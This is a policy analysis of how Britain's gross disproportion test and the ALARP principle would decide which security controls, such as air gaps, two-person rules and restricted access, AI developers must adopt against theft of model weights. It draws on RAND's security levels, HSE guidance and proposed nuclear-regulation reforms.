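# Gross disproportion tests for choosing which security controls on AI model weights are required

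## The decision to be made: how much security model weights need

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British safety law that requires an organisation to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test developed around physical dangers such as those of coal mines and nuclear plants, but the companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar decision. Each holds model weights whose theft could harm many people outside the company, and each could spend very little or a great deal on guarding them.

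### What a thief would get

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to rebuild such a model needs comparable computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model on. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

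A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but none of this works on a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can duplicate the file and pass it on. RAND counts at least one case of this happening to a leading model, and perhaps two, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A leak also makes the developer's own copy easier to attack. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI hazards and remedies, access to the weights makes it easier to find inputs that cause the model to fail, to elicit its dangerous capabilities and to extract confidential training data.

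Size is on the defender's side. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. If the only link out of a data centre passes one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file needs more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. (None of this concerns developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. Guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.)

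### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts possible thieves into five classes by their resources rather than their motives. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and a system reaches a level when it can probably defeat that class of attacker and every weaker one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprints the five classes in full.

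| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals in search of easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with smaller means but real access |
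| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The two kinds of state operation differ in frequency as well as size. The top countries can run operations of the SL4 kind more than 100 times a year, whereas there are only a handful of top-priority operations. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 is therefore guessing whether a state would make stealing its weights one of those few priorities. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The most expensive level thus comes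 with the weakest assurance, which matters when weighing cost against benefit.

To work out what each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen credentials, breaking the access control system and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI (such as reconstructing a model from its answers), eavesdropping and breaking into isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting staff. The vectors range from exploiting unpatched software to military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for every attacker below the SL4 class but feasible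 for states.

Many of these vectors are separate routes to the same file, so heavy spending against hackers does not protect the weights from an employee who takes a bribe. The benefit of any one control therefore depends on which other routes the developer has secured.

Cost rises steeply with the security level. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Both views imply that the extra spending on SL5 buys little, so the case for it rests on the views of the experts in between.

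### The SL5 Standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The most detailed list of controls for that level so far is the March draft (version 0.1) of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work in the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The group states on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at the leading developers does not reach SL5.

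The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures with long lead times, such as special buildings, new chip features and staff vetting, because the group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The assumed attacker is the strongest that RAND describes, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The main use case is a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them. This matters for cost because isolating a model is less expensive when outside customers do not need to reach it.

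Three of the draft's controls serve as test cases here because each would change researchers' daily work. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. The draft puts the whole development network behind an air gap and keeps the weights in further isolated enclaves inside that network. A two-person rule requires a second person to be physically present or to approve the action. The draft requires two cleared people in the rooms that house the system and two approvals for critical operations on the weights. Restricted access limits which staff can reach the weights and what they can do with them. The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity tiers and, inside the enclaves, bans interactive coding, in which a researcher writes and runs code on the spot.

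### What the levels leave open

A developer could accept all of this and still not know whether it has to pay for any of it. RAND states that the levels do not by themselves "imply what security outcomes are required". The Task Force describes an option but does not say when a developer should take it.

RAND's 2026 report takes the same approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what an organisation would need to protect a given technique against a given attacker, but leave organisations to decide whether they want that protection, based on their own "assessments, priorities, and cost-benefit analyses". The summary published with the report in July 2026 repeats that organisations must weigh each technique's value and potential for misuse against the costs of protection. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures are necessary against strong attackers and that such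 measures are expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs in a particular organisation, and more engineering detail will not settle that.

Developers' own policies have not settled how much security weights need either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores such policies, quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures from RAND's report if its models prove proficient at specified dangerous tasks. The developer aims to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and, eventually, for states. For quantitative security thresholds, the review gave zero to the developer, which had set none.

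RAND made a good argument in 2024 against leaving this decision to each company. Without a shared standard, organisations reach very different conclusions about what security is adequate. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem when its security has broad effects on society.

A small calculation brings out the difference. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a 2% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and that a theft would do £10 billion of harm to everyone affected:

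Expected loss = 0.02 × £10 billion = £200 million a year.

Suppose that a control would cut the chance of theft to 1%, so that the expected loss falls to £100 million a year. The harm averted is the fall in the probability of theft times the harm a theft would cause, which here is also £100 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis on behalf of society would favour the control if it cost less than that. But if only £500 million of the £10 billion would fall on the developer, the benefit to the developer is 0.01 × £500 million, or £5 million a year. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore reject a control costing £6 million a year, even though it would avert £100 million a year in expected harm to society as a whole.

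### What the test would add, and whether any law applies it

The gross disproportion test would change this calculation in two ways. First, it would make the developer a duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for reducing a risk, so the calculation would include harm to other people. Second, it would require some controls that cost more than the harm they avert. If the control in the example cost £150 million a year, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because it averts only £100 million of harm. Under the test, the developer would still have to adopt it unless £150 million is grossly more than £100 million. Analysts express that judgement as a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a measure counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of three, chosen here only for illustration, the developer would have to adopt controls costing up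 to £300 million a year. It could reject anything more expensive, and the remaining risk would be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Unlike a bare instruction to reach SL5, the test therefore limits how much the developer must spend.

A search found no law or published proposal that applies the test to the theft of model weights, though one may exist. There are, however, laws on the security of weights. The advocacy group ARI counts three American states with statutes on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require security measures such as the protection of weights. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, would class unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety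 incident". But a duty to protect weights does not settle how much to spend on protecting them. RAND researchers who outlined several ways of enforcing AI security name proportionality as a guiding principle, which is looser than gross disproportion and has no built-in preference for safety.

Other work has applied the gross disproportion test to AI. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that help run power grids, must reduce risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is an interpretation of the Act, which itself refers to "appropriate" measures and "acceptable" remaining risk. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the same principle to engineers who use complex models in safety-critical work.

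In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) come closest to addressing the developers of frontier models. They want safety cases for such models, meaning structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, to follow the practice of older industries, including ALARP. They observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way to ease the problem. ALARP can help only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. They also point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. Unlike a hazard such as a corroding pipe, a thief might study the inspection schedule and wait for a gap in it.

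Applying the test to model weights is therefore hypothetical. It means working out what British safety law would require if Parliament made AI developers duty holders for the theft of their weights.

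## What "reasonably practicable" means in law

A law that gave AI developers a duty to protect their weights from theft would probably borrow its wording from British safety statutes, which require duty holders to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament has never defined that phrase, so its meaning comes mainly from a few sentences by two judges in a 1949 case about a coal mine.

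### The scales in Edwards

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a miner was killed when part of the side of an underground road fell on him. The mining legislation of the time required the Board, which ran the pit, to keep the road's roof and sides secure, but gave it a defence if that was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had to decide how much an owner must do before it can rely on that defence.

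Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner could prop up every yard of every road, but does not have to. Instead, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the precaution involves, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the owner shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk "insignificant" next to the sacrifice, this meets the burden of proof and the owner may leave the precaution out. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, reproduces this passage for its inspectors. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

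Asquith also said that the owner must make this computation before any accident happens. Neither a death nor years without one therefore proves whether the owner did enough.

The test deliberately favours safety, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. Neither example includes the probability of the accident. The decision about the explosion is easy if it would otherwise happen next year, but much harder if its chance is one in a million. A developer worried that a foreign state will steal its model weights does not know the probability.

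HSE acknowledges that there is "little guidance from the courts" on what the duty means. Much of the test that inspectors apply is therefore HSE's own reading of Asquith and Tucker, which a court could correct.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase to almost every employer in Great Britain. Section 2 covers employees, and section 3 covers everyone else whom the business may affect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes these duties as goal-based, meaning that the Act sets the aim and usually leaves the duty holder to choose the means.

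Section 3 is the nearest existing model for a duty about stolen weights, because most of the people at risk would not be the developer's employees. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors need not wait until someone is hurt. HSE expects duty holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and only risks that they can control or whose consequences they can mitigate. These can include risks from outside events.

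However, the Act covers only risks to health, safety and welfare. If a law on weights kept that limit, deaths from a pathogen designed with the help of a stolen model would count towards the risk, but money lost to fraud would not. Parliament could define the duty more broadly. Britain's regulations on major industrial accidents, for example, also cover harm to the environment.

A breach of these duties is a crime. The prosecution has to prove that the employer exposed people to a risk. Unusually for a criminal trial, section 40 of the Act then requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". The accused has to show this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. The owner also had the burden of proof in Edwards, which was a civil claim.

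The burden of proof could decide a case about model weights. Suppose that a developer rejected a control costing £2 million a year, and expert witnesses estimated that it would have prevented between £50,000 and £5 million of harm a year. The cost is 40 times the benefit at the low end and less than half the benefit at the high end. Under section 40, the developer has to persuade the court that the low estimates are more likely to be right, and it will struggle if it didn't compare the cost with the benefit when it rejected the control. If the prosecution instead had to prove that the control was reasonably practicable, this uncertainty would probably protect the developer.

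Engineers and regulators mostly use the term ALARP for this duty. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a guide for the nuclear industry, treats it as the usual name. HSE uses ALARP and the statutory phrase interchangeably except in formal legal documents, which must use the statute's wording. Strictly, the statutory phrase describes how far the duty holder must go, and ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once it has done so.

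HSE warns its staff that risks that are ALARP will still sometimes harm people. Where several options pass the test, HSE expects the duty holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk. It considers that the law rules out a less protective option, even if it is significantly cheaper.

### The dispute over "gross"

The word "gross" is not in the Act. Lord Mance objected to it in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing loss among workers in the knitting industry. At paragraph 84, quoted in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), he called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In his view, an employer only has to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable.

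Lawyers disagree about whether this changed the law. Lower courts must follow the reasoning on which a Supreme Court decision rests, but other remarks in the judgment are only persuasive. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) reports that some people regard Lord Mance's comment as binding and others do not. One reason for doubt is that the claim in Baker arose under the Factories Act 1961, an older statute with similar wording. The Taskforce also found that the cases were inconsistent long before Baker, since courts in early cases asked only whether time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved".

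HSE has not changed its position. Its guidance for new staff, which it updated in July 2024, still sets out the gross disproportion test.

Even if Lord Mance's comment is binding, its effect is unclear. He referred employers back to the words "reasonably practicable", which do not specify how far a cost may exceed a benefit, so removing "gross" does not by itself limit the ratio of cost to benefit to one to one.

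### Recommendation 8

The government set up the Taskforce in 2025, under the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. Its final report came out that November with 47 recommendations. Recommendation 8 would settle the argument about "gross" by secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an existing Act. The question would no longer be whether a measure is grossly disproportionate but whether it is proportionate, in the light of six considerations:

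- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- the scale of the potential impact, in both the degree of harm and the number of people it might foreseeably affect
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, either altogether, to some extent or in a particular way.

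The wording can be traced to a submission to the Taskforce by Burges Salmon, the law firm where Nail works. Nail describes the recommended test as "substantively identical" to the one the firm had proposed.

Most of the list matches Asquith's test, which weighed likelihood and severity against money, time and trouble. The items on guidance and desirable activities go beyond it. Ministers could use guidance to change the result without changing the law again. The value of the activity itself would also become a reason to leave out a precaution, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce observes that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. HSE already makes a small allowance of this kind. It may have to accept a design if the business could not achieve its essential purpose without it, but it expects such cases to be rare. Under Recommendation 8 a developer could make this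 kind of argument much more freely. For example, it could argue against an air gap because the air gap would prevent it from offering its best model to the public.

### One measure under both tests

A hypothetical control that costs £4 million a year and prevents £1 million of expected harm a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would leave society £3 million a year worse off.

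Under the gross disproportion test, the developer must adopt the control unless it can prove that a four-to-one ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate. The result depends on the disproportion factor that suits the risk, and the next section covers how regulators choose one. A factor of five would make the control compulsory at any cost up to £5 million, while a factor of three would lower that limit to £3 million and let the developer refuse. Asquith's wording makes refusal harder, since £1 million is not obviously "insignificant" beside £4 million.

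Recommendation 8 contains no such presumption. The developer would argue that spending four times what a precaution is worth is not proportionate, and it would be right on most ordinary uses of the word. But it might still lose, because nothing in the list limits spending to the value of the harm averted. A regulator could decide that a hazard capable of killing thousands justifies spending £4 million to avert £1 million of expected harm. The two tests could therefore give different results for this control, though they might not.

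The two tests would give the same result for most other controls. A control costing £500,000 for the same benefit passes both, and one costing £1 billion fails both. The results would differ only for controls that cost more than they are worth but not grossly more. Recommendation 8 does not mention the burden of proof. If section 40 stayed as it is, the developer would still have to prove its case, but under a less demanding test.

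### What the government has done since

The UK government's reply of 13 March 2026 is inconsistent about whether it will keep the existing test. In the main text of *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers note that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promise to define it in legislation, to help employers in the nuclear industry. In an annex, they promise regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act to clarify the legal definition of "proportionality", having regard to the suggestions of the Taskforce, which had pointed to section 50. Defining "grossly disproportionate" would keep the existing test, while defining proportionality on the Taskforce's lines would replace it. The law firm Reed Smith, in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, took the government to be promising a definition of "grossly disproportionate". The drafting of the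 main text is not reassuring, because it reverses the current test by saying that the benefit, rather than the cost, must not be grossly disproportionate.

Ministers also promised that no option they take forward will reduce the protection of workers and the public. That promise is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 8 as the Taskforce wrote it. If disproportion no longer had to be gross to excuse a duty holder, some precautions that are compulsory now would become optional.

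The plan was to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year. In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a briefing by barristers, found very little information about the bill's contents in late July. The barristers thought the bill might have to amend the 1974 Act, or supply a new power, to give the change a clear basis in statute. They added that enacting Recommendation 8 could affect how proportionality is judged in every high-hazard industry the Act governs.

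Progress since then has been slow. In late September, Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported a Centre for British Progress assessment that found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Related government clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) says all the reforms are due by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines, and Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) repeated that date in late November. A search in early December 2026 found no consultation paper on Recommendation 8, no draft regulations and no bill before Parliament, though it may have missed one. On that evidence, British regulators still apply the gross disproportion test.

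### Whether the bias towards safety is worth keeping

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that ALARP sometimes forces risks ever lower even where the benefit is negligible. It cites the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose developers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation during the British assessment of the design. This expensive change cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In a dispute about how the reactor handled spent fuel, an inspector's alternatives included a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long.

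These examples show waste, but they give little reason to change the test. An expensive filter with a negligible benefit already fails the gross disproportion test, and the Taskforce itself calls the inspector's alternatives "grossly disproportionate". The existing law also allowed the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, to press for proportionate earthquake controls on a new building, which the Taskforce reports saved about £94 million and nine months.

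People inside the industry say much the same. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, told the Taskforce that the framework is mostly proportionate but that regulators sometimes apply it disproportionately. ONR accepts that both industry and regulators have interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. However, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the Taskforce asserts over-caution without evidence readers can readily check.

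The Taskforce's better argument is about what the money and time could otherwise achieve. It calculates that one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by displacing gas, yet regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions. A rule that makes a company spend £4 million to prevent £1 million of harm can leave people worse off overall if the expense delays something more valuable. AI developers could make the same argument about medical research that their models would speed up, and it would deserve an answer.

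The Taskforce also says Britain is an outlier because nobody uses "gross disproportion" internationally. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to drop a similar standard for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

On the other side, 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) defends caution as a founding principle of nuclear regulation, because failure could be catastrophic. It warns that regulators will start to judge proportionality from a lower baseline once ministers describe caution as inefficiency. A margin is also useful in practice because the duty holder usually produces the estimates of cost and harm, and it saves money if the harm looks small. Excusing the duty holder only when the cost is grossly disproportionate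 to the harm allows for some bias in those estimates.

HSE bases the bias on the Edwards judgment, especially Tucker's remark about cost, and also cites the imprecision of risk estimates in its favour. If a duty holder underestimates a small risk, a few more people may be injured, but the same mistake about a large risk could kill many. Giving more weight to safety as the risk rises partly compensates for such mistakes. HSE adds that estimates are generally most uncertain for unlikely events with severe consequences, a description that fits the theft of model weights by a state. But a factor of three or ten makes up only for errors of about that size, and estimates of the chance of such a theft could be wrong by far more.

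## The disproportion factor and the levels of risk it depends on

The disproportion factor decides whether a developer may refuse the control that costs £4 million a year and averts £1 million of expected harm. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a guide for inspectors, gives the rule as a comparison. The duty holder may leave a measure out if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The cost is the sacrifice, net of savings, and the benefit is the harm averted over the same period. Rearranging the formula gives the most that a duty holder can have to spend on a measure:

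maximum required spending = disproportion factor × harm averted.

HSE wants the factor to rise with the risk, so the developer has to know roughly how high the risk is before using the formula.

### The factors in use

The usual starting point is a set of figures that HSE gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE says its nuclear inspectors started from these figures and its inspectors of other hazardous sites used similar rules of thumb. On the Sizewell figures, a developer could refuse the £4 million control if the risk to the public was low, but would have to adopt it if the risk was high.

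HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of chemical plants and similar sites, sets the factor on a sliding scale. It is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are almost low enough to ignore, and at least 10 for risks that are almost too high to allow. Inspectors use professional judgement for risks in between. They should insist on any measure with a ratio of 2 or less, because 2 may not differ significantly from 1 when the estimates are uncertain. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes much the same scale in nuclear practice, from 1 at the bottom to 10 at the top.

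UKOPA, the pipeline operators' trade association, has a simpler rule. Its guide *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own value. For a low risk to the public, a pipeline company following this advice might spend five times as much as the Sizewell figure would require.

None of these numbers is legally binding. HSE has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and leaves that to be judged case by case, and no court has set a number. A developer that used a factor of 2 to justify refusing a control would be relying on a regulator's rule of thumb, which a judge could reject.

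### A worked example from a chemical plant

HSE illustrates the method with a plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. To find the benefit of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by a money value per casualty, the annual chance of an explosion and the 25 years.

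| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each (2003) | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

An explosion would do about £37 million of harm at these values, but it is so unlikely that the expected harm over the plant's life is less than £10,000. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. A measure that only halved the chance of an explosion would avert half as much harm, so the limit would also halve.

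HSE offers this as a coarse way of screening measures, and it leaves out inflation and discounting (giving less weight to costs and benefits that come later). The result depends heavily on the probability of an explosion. If that were 1 in 1,000 a year, the same company might have to spend £9.3 million. Engineers can base such estimates on how often valves and tanks have failed before, but developers of leading AI models have only one or two known leaks to learn from, and no record of how often a stolen model leads to deaths.

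The 25-year period also matters, because a control that protects only one model, which may be obsolete in two years, has much less time to avert harm than a secure building that will hold a series of models.

### When the estimates may be wrong

A duty holder that wants to reject a measure usually has to show how the result changes when the inputs change. HSE notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. If the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the possible error, it is not a "compelling indication" that the measure is unreasonable.

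Suppose that eliminating the risk at the chemical plant would cost £200,000. This is about 21.5 times the benefit, a little more than twice the disproportion factor of 10. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, the cost would have to exceed about £280,000 for the company's case for refusing to be compelling. The company can avoid needing this extra margin by using the most pessimistic plausible inputs from the start.

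The rule gives strange results for model weights. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the estimated harm from theft could be wrong by a factor of 100, a developer facing a disproportion factor of 10 would have a compelling case against a control only when it cost 1,000 times its estimated benefit. The developer could have to spend £1 billion to avert £1 million of expected harm. HSE is very unlikely to have intended that. The developer would do better to argue about the most pessimistic plausible estimate, since the outcome would depend on it.

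### Three regions of risk

The choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 depends on where the risk lies on a scale that HSE first published in 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the Sizewell B inquiry, had recommended that HSE tell the public what levels of risk it considered tolerable. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means living with it to gain some benefit while reducing it further where possible, from accepting it, which means taking it more or less as it is.

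HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scale from nuclear power to every industry that HSE regulates. The scale has three regions, with boundaries based on a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Region | Annual risk of death for one person | What the duty holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in rare cases |
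| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Adopt every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow good practice, and usually nothing more |

For comparison, HSE estimated in 1992 that the annual risk of dying was about 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home and 1 in 10 million from lightning.

The tolerable region is the only one where weighing costs against benefits decides whether a control is required. HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to justify an unacceptable risk, and it rarely asks for one when the risk is broadly acceptable.

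The probability of harm enters the calculation twice because a higher probability raises both the harm a measure is expected to avert and the disproportion factor. For the public, the risk at the top of the tolerable region is 100 times the risk at the bottom, so a measure that halves the risk averts 100 times as much harm at the top. If the factor also rises from 1 to 10, the maximum required spending is 1,000 times as high. An analyst who misjudges the probability will therefore misjudge the maximum spending by a larger proportion.

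A duty holder might try to exploit this by adopting a cheap control first, so that the risk falls and a lower factor applies to the expensive controls. HSE prevents this by telling inspectors to compare every option, or combination of options, with the same baseline. Under this rule, a developer could not use a new two-person rule to reduce the factor for an air gap.

### Accidents that kill many people

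The limits for individuals are of little use for judging disasters, because a disaster can kill thousands while adding almost nothing to the average person's risk. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for a single major industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements.

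HSE warns that this criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE also sets no separate limit for accidents that would kill far more than 50 people. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide to major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, filled this gap by assuming that the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly would have to be ten times as rare. HSE put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region about 100 times lower than this limit.

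### Where the theft of model weights would fall

The regions depend on deaths, so a developer has to estimate how often a theft would lead to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of theft is 2% a year and that one theft in 1,000 leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people in Britain. The chance of such an attack is then 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000 a year. HSE's criteria put this single risk in three different regions:

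- Britain has about 70 million people, so each person's annual risk of dying in the attack is about 1 in 35 million. This is far inside the broadly acceptable region and lower than the risk from lightning.
- Under the criterion for 50 or more deaths, 1 in 50,000 is a tenth of the limit, which makes the risk tolerable.
- If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in 10 million a year for an attack that kills 100,000 people. The risk is 200 times too high and therefore unacceptable.

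Individual risk is the least suitable measure here, since the harm is spread over a whole population. HSE says that concern about effects on society often matters far more than individual risk in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. Inspectors of hazardous sites should consider both, and should require a control if either shows that it is reasonably practicable. But HSE's withdrawn guidance included a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that were high only for society as a whole. A regulator of model weights could not simply adopt HSE's practice and would need its own clear rule.

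Reducing the limit in proportion to the number of deaths also fails for the largest harms. For an event that killed all eight billion people, the limit would be 1 in 800 billion a year, and nobody could show that a risk was that low. An infinite harm, of the kind Feakins and colleagues discuss, would be unacceptable at any probability above zero, so costs would never be weighed.

Thieves make the classification even less reliable. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) points out that an intelligent and motivated adversary can make the real risk substantially higher than engineers estimate. A developer might therefore place its risk in the tolerable region when it is unacceptable.

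The region would also differ from model to model. Stealing a model that gives criminals little help adds almost nothing to anyone's risk, so the risk could be broadly acceptable on every measure. It is hard to argue the same for a model that could help its thief kill thousands of people. For such a model, the dispute would be about whether the risk is tolerable or unacceptable, and the answer depends on what fraction of thefts would lead to an attack, which nobody knows. In the example, if one theft in a million led to an attack instead of one in 1,000, the risk would be tolerable even under the strictest criterion.

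### What each answer would require

If the risk of theft were unacceptable, the developer would have to reduce it or stop holding the weights, whatever the cost. HSE has seen few activities banned on these grounds, but one reason it gives for a ban is that nobody can find a control they are confident would work. British regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure to it is so hard to control. The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation took a similar view of model weights. If they are right, and such an operation is likely and dangerous enough, the regions would lead to a ban on the model rather than a longer list of controls.

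New technologies are especially likely to cause this problem. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises a British military standard based on ALARP because there may be no practicable way to make a new technology safe enough for the people it affects. The principle might then seem too rigorous to a developer that has to give up a valuable model, and too lax to the public if the regulator allows the model because nothing more is practicable.

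If the risk were tolerable, the developer would have to weigh each control's cost against its benefit, using a disproportion factor between 1 and 10. For a theft that could kill thousands, a regulator would probably start near 10, as HSE does in its chemical plant example because the consequences are high. The £4 million control would then be compulsory. Weighing air gaps, two-person rules and restricted access one by one makes sense only if the risk is tolerable.

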